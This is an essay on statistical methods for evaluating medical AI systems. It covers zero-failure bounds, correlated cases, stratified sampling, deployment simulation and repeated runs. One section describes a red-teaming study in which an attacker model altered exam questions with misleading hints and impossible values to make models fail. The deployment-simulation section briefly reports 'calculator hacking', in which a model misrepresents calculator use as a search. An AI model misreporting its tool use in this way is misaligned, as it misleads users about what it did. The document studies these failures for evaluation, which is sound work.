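Synthetic vignettes let the evaluator change one thing at a time, but it is hard to avoid changing other things too. For *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), a language model retold 1,000 exam vignettes in a clinical voice, a voice shaped by money and work worries, and a voice shaped by family and tradition. A separate check confirmed that the retellings kept every original fact. But three other model graders found added details that could affect diagnosis or treatment in 79% to 94% of the retellings in the two non-clinical voices. A model that changes its answer on such a retelling may be reacting to the added details rather than the voice.

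### What an adversarial search proves

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, looks for inputs that make a system fail. A large medical example is *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, *Nature Health*, 2026), which introduced DAS (Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic red-teaming) and used it to test 15 language models in four areas: robustness, privacy, bias and false medical content. The robustness test included a sixteenth model.

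To test robustness, Pan and colleagues sampled, for each model, 100 MedQA questions it had answered correctly, and had another language model, the attacker, alter them. The attacker could replace the correct option with "none of the options are correct", reword the question to ask which treatment was not appropriate, or add plausible wrong options. It could also insert irrelevant details, add misleading hints such as a colleague's opinion, or change a number to an impossible value, such as a body temperature of 48°C. It had up to five rounds per question, with access to the model's earlier answers, and stopped at the first wrong one. On average, the models ended up getting 94% of their sampled questions wrong. The most resistant model still failed on 69%.

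These results prove that the failures exist, and developers can study each successful attack. A correct exam answer was poor evidence that these models would cope with an altered version of the same question. Some of the altered questions were faulty, but this can explain only a small part of the result, because physicians who checked samples judged between 86% and 97% valid, depending on the type of alteration. The models also failed on open-ended questions. In tests on 192 health conversations, the attacker rewrote each prompt only once, yet in more than 70% of cases the six best models broke a safety or quality criterion they had previously met.

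The 94% is the share of questions on which at least one of the attacker's several attempts succeeded, not the share of patients who would receive a wrong answer. If each attempt had an independent 43% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed on 1 − 0.57⁵, or 94%, of questions. The real attempts were not independent, because the attacker learned from each answer, but the calculation shows how much the number of attempts matters. Selecting questions that a model got right once also includes some it got right by luck, and those answers might have changed if the researchers had simply asked again. Nobody knows how often real users would write prompts like the attacker's. Misleading hints from a colleague seem plausible in a clinic, but inverted exam questions do not.

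The study's other headline figures come from lists the researchers assembled to provoke particular failures. The hallucination test used 131 prompts on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already produced false content, so the rate of about 74% applies to prompts known to be difficult. The 86% privacy figure comes from 81 requests that would break privacy rules if the model simply complied. In the bias test, adding one sentence, such as an appeal to a senior colleague's view, changed the model's usual answer in 81% of 415 scenarios on average. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, though the method can be rerun.

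Kaur argues that an adaptive campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers before it. A failed campaign is evidence that a system is safe only to the extent that the attack breaks unsafe systems more often than acceptable ones. Suppose an attack breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If a system withstands it, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the attack instead breaks 85% of acceptable systems, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. To interpret a DAS result this way, an evaluator would have to run the same attacks on a system already known to be acceptable in practice.

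### How many cases without a failure

Suppose the evaluator draws n patients at random, runs the system once on each, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is μ, the probability of this result is (1 − μ)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of μ that makes this probability exactly 5%, since any higher rate would produce a clean test less often than that. Solving (1 − μ)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

μ_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

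*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives this formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. The rule of three approximates it. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − μ) = −2.996, and for small μ, ln(1 − μ) is close to −μ, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, we need 2,995 cases with no failures (n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2, rounded up). Smaller tests can easily miss failures this rare. Kaur calculates that a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass a 520-case test without a failure 59% of the time.

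If one case fails, the upper bound is the value of μ at which zero or one failure has a combined probability of 5%:

(1 − μ)ⁿ + nμ(1 − μ)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

For more failures, we add the corresponding binomial terms. This is the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, bound.

| Failures observed | Cases needed to put the rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,290 |
| 3 | about 7,750 |

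The evaluator should choose a row before starting. Someone who plans for 2,995 cases, sees one failure and then continues to 4,740 gives the system two chances to pass. A system that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 would pass this two-stage test about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

A test plan that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the maximum allowed, would still have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 cases. If the plan allowed one failure in 4,740 cases, the same system would pass about 92% of the time. The additional 1,745 cases are probably worth collecting if rejecting the system would have serious consequences.

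When a test finds no failures, the usual formula for error bars, based on the normal distribution, gives a margin of error of zero, as if the failure rate were known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests and consider Clopper-Pearson intervals too wide. For a safety claim, I would accept the extra width because it makes the claim more cautious. Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, whose upper limit after zero failures in n cases is about 3.7/n, so a report should state whether its interval is one-sided or two-sided.

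Comparing the failure rates of two products is a different task from bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that if one product fails 0.5% of the time and another 1%, an evaluator needs about 3,700 cases for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The bound covers only failures the grader would notice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a grader catches only half of all failures, finding none in 2,995 cases puts the upper bound on the true rate at 0.2%, not 0.1%.

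The upper bound also applies only to the average failure rate across the patients sampled. After 2,995 cases without a failure, the system could still fail every time on almost 1 patient in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups too. If the 2,995 patients include 30 on dialysis, the upper bound on the failure rate for dialysis patients is 9.5%.

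### When cases are related

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Many benchmarks contain several versions of the same vignette, and a system that fails on one version is more likely to fail on the others.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this tendency. For outputs that either pass or fail, it is the share of the total variance that lies between vignettes, so it would be 0 if all failures were sporadic and 1 if every affected vignette failed in all its versions. With m versions of each vignette, the variance of the overall failure rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

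design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The formula comes from survey research, where interviewing ten members of one family gives less information than interviewing ten strangers. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models and notes that the average number of versions can reasonably be used when the number varies. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

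Suppose an evaluator writes 300 vignettes, rewords each one to make ten versions, and runs every version once. If the correlation between outputs from the same vignette (ρ) is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 3,000 outputs count as about 545 independent cases. With no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.55%, instead of the 0.1% it would give for 3,000 independent cases. More rewordings help very little, because at ρ = 0.5 even an unlimited number would make the 300 vignettes equivalent to no more than 600 independent cases.

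The 0.55% upper bound from the design effect is an approximation. Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a beta-binomial model. In this example, that model gives an upper bound of 0.34%. The bound would be 0.50% if every affected vignette instead failed on half its versions at random. Both are below 0.55%, so the design-effect figure is somewhat cautious here.

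A test with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, the correlation between results on versions of the same vignette, because every result is the same. The evaluator has to take a value from an earlier test of a similar system or assume the worst case, ρ = 1. Under that assumption, the ten versions of a vignette count as one case, so it takes about 300 vignettes with no failures to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

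Measured correlations are often high, as they were across versions of the same consultation in NOHARM. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, built about 45 questions from each underlying rule. The correlation within a rule was about 0.9, so the benchmark's effective sample size was only about 130. Accounting for this raised the margin of error on a 75% score from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

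The same can happen with clinical questions about real records. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* compared answers to two equivalent wordings of its 1,664 questions. After expert review, only 35 pairs had one correct and one incorrect answer, and the error was clinically significant in 16 of these. The first wording alone had produced 48 clinically significant errors, so at least 32 of those 48 questions apparently got a wrong answer with the second wording too.

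Repeated ratings of the same item are also correlated, so they add less information than independent ratings would. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times. On one benchmark, the correlations between these ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

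Real records can also be related, for example when one patient has several visits. The simplest solution is to sample one visit per patient. If the budget allows 3,000 outputs, one output from each of 3,000 patients gives a better estimate of the overall failure rate than ten outputs from each of 300 patients.

### Sampling more patients from rare groups

A simple random sample contains few patients from rare groups. If 1% of a hospital's patients are on dialysis, a sample of 3,000 will include about 30 of them, too few for a useful estimate. The evaluator can instead draw a fixed number of patients from each group, then weight each group by its share of the hospital's patients when calculating the overall rate.

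Suppose the system fails on 10% of dialysis patients and 1% of all others. The table compares a simple random sample with one that deliberately includes 300 dialysis patients.

| | 3,000 random patients | 300 on dialysis, 2,700 others |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures among dialysis patients | 3 | 30 |
| Expected failures among other patients | about 30 | 27 |
| Standard error of the dialysis failure rate | 5.5 points | 1.7 points |
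| Overall failure rate before weighting | 1.09% | 1.90% |
| Overall failure rate after weighting | 1.09% | 1.09% |
| Standard error of the weighted overall rate | 0.19 points | 0.19 points |

In the second design, the raw rate of 57 failures in 3,000, or 1.90%, is too high because dialysis patients make up 10% of the sample. Weighting the strata by the hospital's case mix corrects this:

0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.09%.

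The dialysis estimate becomes about three times as precise, while the overall estimate loses almost no precision. Sampling too many dialysis patients would make the overall estimate less precise. If neither stratum had any failures, the upper bound on the overall rate would be about 0.11% with 300 dialysis patients, but about 0.2% with 1,500 patients from each stratum, because only half the sample would represent most of the hospital's patients.

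The weights are correct only if the evaluator knows how likely each patient was to be selected. Working this out can be complicated, as the NHS medication study shows. From a test set of 200,000 patients, Normand and colleagues identified 8,326 (about 4%) whose records met at least one of ten indicators of unsafe prescribing. They drew 100 of these, spread across the ten indicators. They chose another 100 without any indicator to match the first group in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent GP activity. They took the final 100, also without indicators, from a larger sample on which they had already run the system, choosing 50 patients it had flagged and 50 it had not.

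The system identified every issue and proposed a correct intervention for 46.9% of the 277 patients who remained after exclusions. The patient mix was intentionally difficult, since patients with indicators made up about a third of the original selection but only 4% of the test set. The researchers used the final group to extrapolate to the wider population. The matched group is less suitable for this because its patients were chosen to resemble the complex ones.

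Oversampling requires the evaluator to know in advance which patients are at risk. Importance sampling applies the same weighting to individual cases and to failures too rare to appear in an ordinary sample.

### Replaying past conversations

An organisation that already runs an AI system has a large sampling frame in its own records. OpenAI has used past ChatGPT conversations to predict how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, Deployment Simulation, which works as follows:

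1. Randomly select user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and remove everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and calculate how often it occurs. This is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

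The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, with personal identifiers removed. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including made-up facts, false claims about using tools, and unsafe help with self-harm. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the final forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results. The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective.

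Researchers compared Deployment Simulation, which uses a random sample, with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts. The gap was smaller across all 27 changes that both methods could predict, including small ones. Deployment Simulation was right about 20 of them and the difficult prompts about 16.

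Predicting the actual rate was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2.

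Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked surprisingly well. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation came closer than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially, which matter most to an evaluator.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from its real failure rate had to come mainly from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

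Even the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations can miss rare behaviour. By the rule of three, finding no instances of a behaviour in them would put its rate below about 1 in 230,000. The researchers claimed only a higher limit, about 1 in 35,000, for new kinds of misbehaviour, because they assumed that their automated search would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. OpenAI presents the method as an addition to red-teaming, which remains necessary for rare and severe failures.

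The ChatGPT study did not use clinical records, and none of its 20 categories measured wrong diagnoses or unsafe doses. Its accuracy figures therefore cannot be applied to a medical system. A hospital could still use the same procedure to replay consultations, but it would need several things that the study left out or only partly solved.

The hospital would need each record exactly as it stood when the original system answered. If a later blood result or the final diagnosis remained in the record, the candidate would have information that was not available at the time. The hospital would also need the scans, letters and other files that came with the case. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with attachments.

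A consultation also depends on the questions asked. The ChatGPT study replayed only one reply at a time. If a candidate system asks about chest pain and the original system did not, the record contains no answer. One way to continue is to simulate the patient. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), a language model plays the patient, and simulated clinical tools return test results written for that case. Clinicians write the patient descriptions and try out the encounters. To use this method for a replay, someone would have to build a simulated patient from each real record and decide what the patient would have said about anything the record omits. The evaluator would then be measuring failures partly on invented answers.

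Systems that place orders need to be tested on a copy of the patient record, so that their actions don't affect anyone's care. OpenAI tried something similar with coding agents by having another model simulate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, a model judge could barely distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. A clinical version would need similar simulations of laboratory systems, drug-interaction checks and appointment calendars.

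Before trusting a forecast, the hospital should replay its current system on its own past cases and compare the failure rate with the one clinicians found in use. A large difference would show that the replay is not realistic enough. A silent trial avoids much of the work of reconstructing past cases, because it runs the candidate system on current patients' data without showing the output to their clinicians.

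## Running each case many times

An evaluator has to run a case several times to estimate p(x), the chance that the system fails on case x. Repeating a case is usually cheaper than finding new patients, because the records and reference answers already exist. The number of repeats worth running depends on how the failures are spread across cases.

### From failure counts to a distribution

The procedure has four steps:

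1. Draw n cases from the sampling frame, and fix the model version, instructions, settings and grader.
2. Run every case k times, each time in a new session so that one output cannot influence the next.
3. Grade every output and record f, the number of failures, for each case.
4. Fit a distribution of p(x) to the n counts.

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends using the locked version and separate sessions. It also suggests a fixed random seed where the provider offers one, but that would defeat the purpose here because, as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, seeding turns five runs into one draw repeated five times. The settings should match those in live use, including the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of removing identifying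 details from clinical notes, found differences between runs on a hosted service even at temperature zero, and one of its models did not accept the setting.

*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* distinguishes repeatability, which is agreement under identical conditions, from reproducibility, which is agreement under planned changes, such as a different user. Rerunning an unchanged case measures only repeatability.

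Evaluators commonly describe the spread of p(x) with a beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b). For a given mean, a smaller a + b puts more cases near 0 and 1. If p(x) follows this distribution and the runs are independent, the number of failures in k runs follows a beta-binomial distribution:

P(f failures) = C(k, f) × B(a + f, b + k − f) / B(a, b).

C(k, f) is the number of ways to choose f runs out of k, and B is the beta function. Software finds the values of a and b that make the observed counts most probable. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) fitted the same model to language models' success on 57 problems.

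Consider system C, with Beta(1, 99), and system D, with Beta(0.02, 1.98). Both fail 1% of the time on average, and both lie between the extremes of systems A and B. Under C, 95% of patients have a failure probability below 3%. Under D, most patients have a probability very close to zero, but about 2.8% have one above 10%, and they account for roughly four fifths of all failures. Five runs on each of 1,000 cases would give these expected counts:

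| Failures in five runs | Cases, system C | Cases, system D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 951.9 | 971.3 |
| 1 | 46.2 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.4 |
| 4 | under 0.01 | 1.7 |
| 5 | under 0.01 | 0.7 |

When each case is run five times, about 4.8% of cases fail at least once under C and 2.9% under D. Almost no cases fail all five times under C, compared with 0.7 per 1,000 under D. Counting these cases is a weak way to tell the systems apart, because a test of D with 1,000 cases has a 50% chance of containing none. Counting cases that fail at least twice is more useful, because the expected numbers in 1,000 cases are about 2 under C and 12 under D.

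The fit also improves the estimate for each case. After f failures in k runs, p(x) follows Beta(a + f, b + k − f), with a mean of (a + f)/(a + b + k). For a case that failed once in five runs, the raw rate is 20%, but the estimate is 1.9% under C and 14.6% under D. The failure is probably bad luck under C, but under D the patient's record deserves a closer look.

The estimates of a and b can be unstable when failures are rare. Zhou, Wen and colleagues found in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) that two or three runs were enough to estimate the spread on a set of 99 coding problems, where failures were common. But system D would produce only three or four double failures in two runs on 1,000 cases, and the whole estimate would depend on them. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the fit is sensitive when the parameters are far below 1, as D's first parameter is. Evaluators should compare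 the fitted counts with the observed ones, and shouldn't use five runs to predict failures over thousands of runs.

Grading errors can be mistaken for either kind of failure. A grader that misreads a correct answer will probably misread it on every run, so the case will look like a systematic failure. Clinicians should therefore check the grading of cases with repeated failures first.

### More cases or more runs

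With n cases and k runs of each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

Var[p(x)]/n + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/(nk).

More cases reduce both terms, but more runs per case reduce only the second. If the total number of outputs, nk, is fixed, the second term is fixed too, and one run per case gives the most precise average.

For system C, Var[p(x)] is about 0.0001 and E[p(x)(1 − p(x))] is about 0.0098. For system D, they are about 0.0033 and 0.0066. Running each of 1,000 cases once gives a standard error of 0.31 percentage points for either system. Running each case five times reduces it to 0.14 points for C but only to 0.21 points for D. Running 5,000 different cases once each would reduce it to 0.14 points for both.

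Zhou and colleagues call the most that repetition can achieve the variance ceiling. Even unlimited runs cannot reduce the variance by more than a factor of

1 + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/Var[p(x)].

For a beta distribution, this ceiling equals 1 + a + b, which is 101 for C and 3 for D. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each coding problem and found a median ceiling of 1.34, so repetition could narrow a typical confidence interval by at most 14%. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

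They also measured how pooling all the runs as if they were independent affects the intervals. The resulting intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for performance on the same 99 problems. Resampling whole cases, as Wu and colleagues did for NOHARM, gives the right width for new problems.

Cost can still favour repetition. Suppose each case costs c₁ to obtain and each run costs c₂. The most precise design for a fixed budget uses

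k = √( E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/Var[p(x)] × c₁/c₂ )

runs per case. For a coding problem, c₂ is little more than the price of generating an answer, because software checks it. In medicine, c₂ includes grading, which may be the largest expense. Say a case costs $20 for the record and its reference answer, a run costs $5 to generate and grade, and the evaluator has $10,000:

| Runs per case | Cases affordable | Standard error, system C | Standard error, system D |
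|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.50 points | 0.50 points |
| 3 | 285 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 222 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 142 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 83 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

The best design uses about 20 runs per case for C and 3 for D. An evaluator who doesn't know whether a system is more like C or D could reasonably choose 3 to 5, which captures most of the gain for C and is close to the best choice for D. Those runs also provide the data for estimating the spread of p(x), which Zhou and colleagues consider the main reason to repeat. Repeating by habit can be wasteful. In a simulation in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), running every item three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a planned allocation of the same budget.

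A pilot can estimate the two variances, but it may use more model calls than it saves. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), a pilot for an arithmetic benchmark took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for the evaluation it was meant to plan. A pilot that large is worth running only if the evaluator reuses its results, for instance when testing each new version of the same product.

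Another option is to run some cases more often than others. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes running every question a few times and then giving more runs to the questions with the most variable results. When failures are rare, nearly every case will have no failures in the first round, so its estimated variability will be zero. The remaining runs would then go to the few cases with mixed results. This is a good way to learn whether those failures recur, but it won't find failures on the other cases. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) instead keeps a beta distribution for every prompt and can count the prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen limit. The method includes some deliberate exploration when choosing the next prompt, and it needed fewer runs than running every prompt equally often.

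### Worst-of-k scores

A worst-of-k score is the average, over all cases, of each case's worst result among k outputs. With pass/fail grading, a case passes only if all k outputs pass, so the expected score is E[(1 − p(x))ᵏ]. Researchers who test agents often call this pass^k.

At k = 5, system C has a worst-of-k score of 95.2%. System D scores higher, at 97.1%, even though it, unlike C, repeatedly fails the same patients. Over 100 runs, about half of C's patients would have at least one failure, compared with 8% of D's. Worst-of-k is therefore a good measure of how many patients will eventually encounter a failure, but it gives higher scores to systems whose failures are concentrated on a few people. Evaluators should also report the share of cases that fail on all k runs.

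If a case failed f times in m runs, the unbiased estimate of its chance of passing k times in a row is C(m − f, k)/C(m, k). *CARM* (2026), a paper on training language models, instead resamples the answers with replacement, which gives scores that are too high on average. For one failure in ten runs and k = 5, the unbiased estimate is 50%, while resampling with replacement gives 59%.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) give an early medical example in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*. They took 60 of the benchmark's 2,069 cases, generated ten responses to each with six models, and scored every response from 0 to 1. They then calculated the expected lowest score among k responses. MedGPT, a medical model, had the best scores at every k, but its score still fell by about a third at k = 10. DeepSeek-R1 fell to about 0.4, the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 dropped by two thirds,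 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended below 0.1.

The ranking needs independent confirmation. Nine of the researchers, including the first author, work for Medlinker, the company that makes MedGPT. The automated grader was DeepSeek-R1, one of the models being tested. Grading errors accumulate in a worst-of-k score. If a grader wrongly gives a low score to 5% of good responses, independently each time, about 40% of cases with ten good responses will have at least one low score. Some of the decline may therefore come from grading errors, although the basic finding that single scores hide much worse outputs is plausible.

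More recently, *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents that work in a patient record. Its 100 tasks were built from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, and required an average of 27 steps, such as searching for test results or placing orders. Fixed checks and model graders assessed the work. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, completed 46% of tasks on a single run but only 28% on all three runs.

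If every task had the same 46% chance of success, about 10% would have succeeded all three times. If each task either always succeeded or always failed, that figure would have been 46%. In a beta distribution that matches both published numbers, differences between tasks account for about half the variance, roughly 36% of tasks would fail all three times, and another 36% would give mixed results. This is a rough estimate from two numbers, but the agent seems to have had many sporadic failures and many systematic ones.

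Newer models are not necessarily more reliable on health questions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models succeeded more often across repeated attempts on every benchmark it studied except HealthBench.

### Ten runs of NHS medication reviews

Normand and colleagues had access to the linked records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. The records contained coded diagnoses, prescriptions and events, but no free-text notes. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and instructed it to find medication problems and propose a specific action for each, without looking anything up.

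One clinician with expertise in medication safety reviewed all 277 patients, a sample deliberately weighted towards difficult cases. The clinician decided whether each issue the system raised was correct, whether the system had missed any, and whether its proposed action was right. The clinician judged that 206 patients had a problem that needed action and 71 did not.

The system flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and left 59 of the other 71 unflagged, so it correctly judged whether anything was wrong for 95.7% of patients. However, it identified all the issues correctly in only 121 of the 206 patients, and it proposed a fully correct action for 71 of those 121. Adding the 59 patients it correctly left unflagged gives 130 fully correct reviews out of 277, or 46.9%.

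The 178 failures fell into five groups:

| Failure pattern | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting too confidently on uncertain information | 51 | Withholding methotrexate because of an interaction, without seeking specialist advice |
| Applying a guideline without considering the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart medicines that a frail 80-year-old woman had stopped nine months earlier |
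| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treating a prescription record as proof that the patient took the drug |
| Factual errors | 25 | Assuming that a drug applied to the skin carries the same risks as one taken by mouth |
| Choosing the right goal but an unsafe way to reach it | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive before discussing an alternative |

Only 14% of the failures were factual errors, so giving the system a drug reference would probably not prevent most of them. Some of the overconfidence may have come from the instructions to act decisively.

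An automated scorer compared each patient's ten runs with the clinician's findings. Of the 190 patients, 27 (14.2%) counted as highly consistent, meaning their scores had a standard deviation below 0.1. On average, a patient's best and worst scores were 0.55 apart. The scorer varied much less than the system, with a mean standard deviation of 0.04 against 0.19, so most of the variation came from the medication reviews.

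The scoring rule exaggerates some of these differences. If a patient has no problem, the score is 1 when the system raises no flag and 0 when it raises one, so a single false alarm in ten runs produces a standard deviation of about 0.3. But when the system had flagged a patient, a repeat run nearly always flagged that patient again. Much of the variation in those patients must have come from which issues the system listed and what it proposed to do about them, so an evaluator who counted only missed patients would have missed this variation and judged the system stable.

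The repeated runs also exposed a weakness in the clinician's review. The clinician saw the system's output while judging each case and may have been influenced by it, an effect called anchoring. Normand and colleagues multiplied the numbers of patients with a problem (206) and without one (71) by the system's rates of repeating its own decisions. They concluded that the system should have agreed with the clinician in only 87.8% of cases, 7.9 points below the observed 95.7%. Their calculation assumes that the system initially flagged none of the 71 patients without a problem, but it had flagged 12. Correcting for this gives about 85%. Either way, a second run would probably have agreed with the clinician less often than the first. We would have no reason to expect such a drop if the clinician had judged the cases without seeing any output.

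### When the orders change but the grade does not

An agent's pass/fail grade can stay the same across runs even when its actions change. Bellibatlu and colleagues examined this on 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a simulated patient record in which agents can request tests, medication and referrals. They ran two small open models on each task five times at each of two temperatures, for 1,000 runs in total. They then compared the orders themselves, including their content and the address on the record server where the agent sent them.

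| | Qwen3-4B, temperature 0.05 | Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an order in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order placed in some runs but not others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Different code, value, drug or dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Pass/fail verdict changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |

With Llama at the higher temperature, the orders differed between runs on all 43 tasks, but the verdict stayed the same on 22. Across both models, the agent failed all five runs on nearly all the tasks where the orders differed but the verdict stayed the same. A benchmark would record these failures as identical, although one run might omit an order and another might contain the wrong value, and the harm to a patient could be quite different.

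Some seemingly trivial differences matter. When the researchers sent the same order to two addresses that the agents had used, the record server accepted it at one and rejected it at the other. But during the benchmark, the agent received a success message in both cases, so it had no reason to try again.

The share of tasks with any difference between runs can only rise as the evaluator adds runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report how often two runs of the same task differ, which doesn't automatically rise with the number of runs. This rate ranged from 8% for Qwen at the lower temperature to 78% for Llama at the higher one. For pass/fail results, its expected value is 2E[p(x)(1 − p(x))], twice the quantity that determines how much repetition helps.

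These percentages probably don't apply to stronger agents. The models were small and compressed to run on local hardware, and GPT-4.1 reached 91% success with a later version of the benchmark's software that makes ordering easier. No agent in the study passed a task on every run while changing the substance of its order. The results therefore show that weak agents fail in inconsistent ways, but they don't show whether capable agents' orders vary when they succeed. *PhysicianBench* tested much stronger models but measured only whether each run succeeded, so it doesn't answer this either.

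### Consistently wrong answers

Some models repeat all their errors, so reruns cannot expose those errors. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), a system called Luna Decisions answered 1,271 questions three times each and never changed an answer. It was 89% accurate, so it got the same 11% of questions wrong on every run.

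Models differ in how many cases they get wrong every time and how many they get wrong only sometimes. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* ran 45 cases ten times each. GPT-3.5 Turbo was wrong on all ten runs for 49% of cases, and right on some runs but wrong on others for 11%. The newer o4-mini-high was wrong on all ten runs for only 9% of cases, but its advice was inconsistent for 44%, so a single run was a poorer guide to what it would do next.

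Stability does not reliably indicate agreement with experts either. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* asked four models for treatment recommendations on 107 patients with liver, pancreatic or bile duct disease, four times per patient. Gemini 3 Pro was the most stable, changing its first recommendation 12.8% of the time, but it matched the hospital's specialist team least often, in 72 cases. GPT-4o was the least stable, at 30.2%, and matched the team in 78. The six-patient difference is too small to suggest that stability is harmful, but greater stability clearly didn't bring better agreement.

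A model can give the same answer every time even when the clinical choice is unclear. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) asked 12 models the same questions ten times. Eleven gave the same answer every time on at least half the cases, and their variability was unrelated to how much physicians disagreed. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, by contrast, models changed their recommendation up to 40% of the time. That study had only four vignettes, all chosen because the right decision was unclear.

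### Are more consistent models more prone to mistakes?

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* reports that models with higher self-consistency reproduced known clinical mistakes more often. The researchers, Mancoridis and Hitzig, measured self-consistency by asking a model to produce something with a certain property and then asking the same model whether its output had that property. They did not measure whether a model gave the same answer on repeated runs. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct and then answers it. They applied 12 such tests to ten models, covering 491 concepts.

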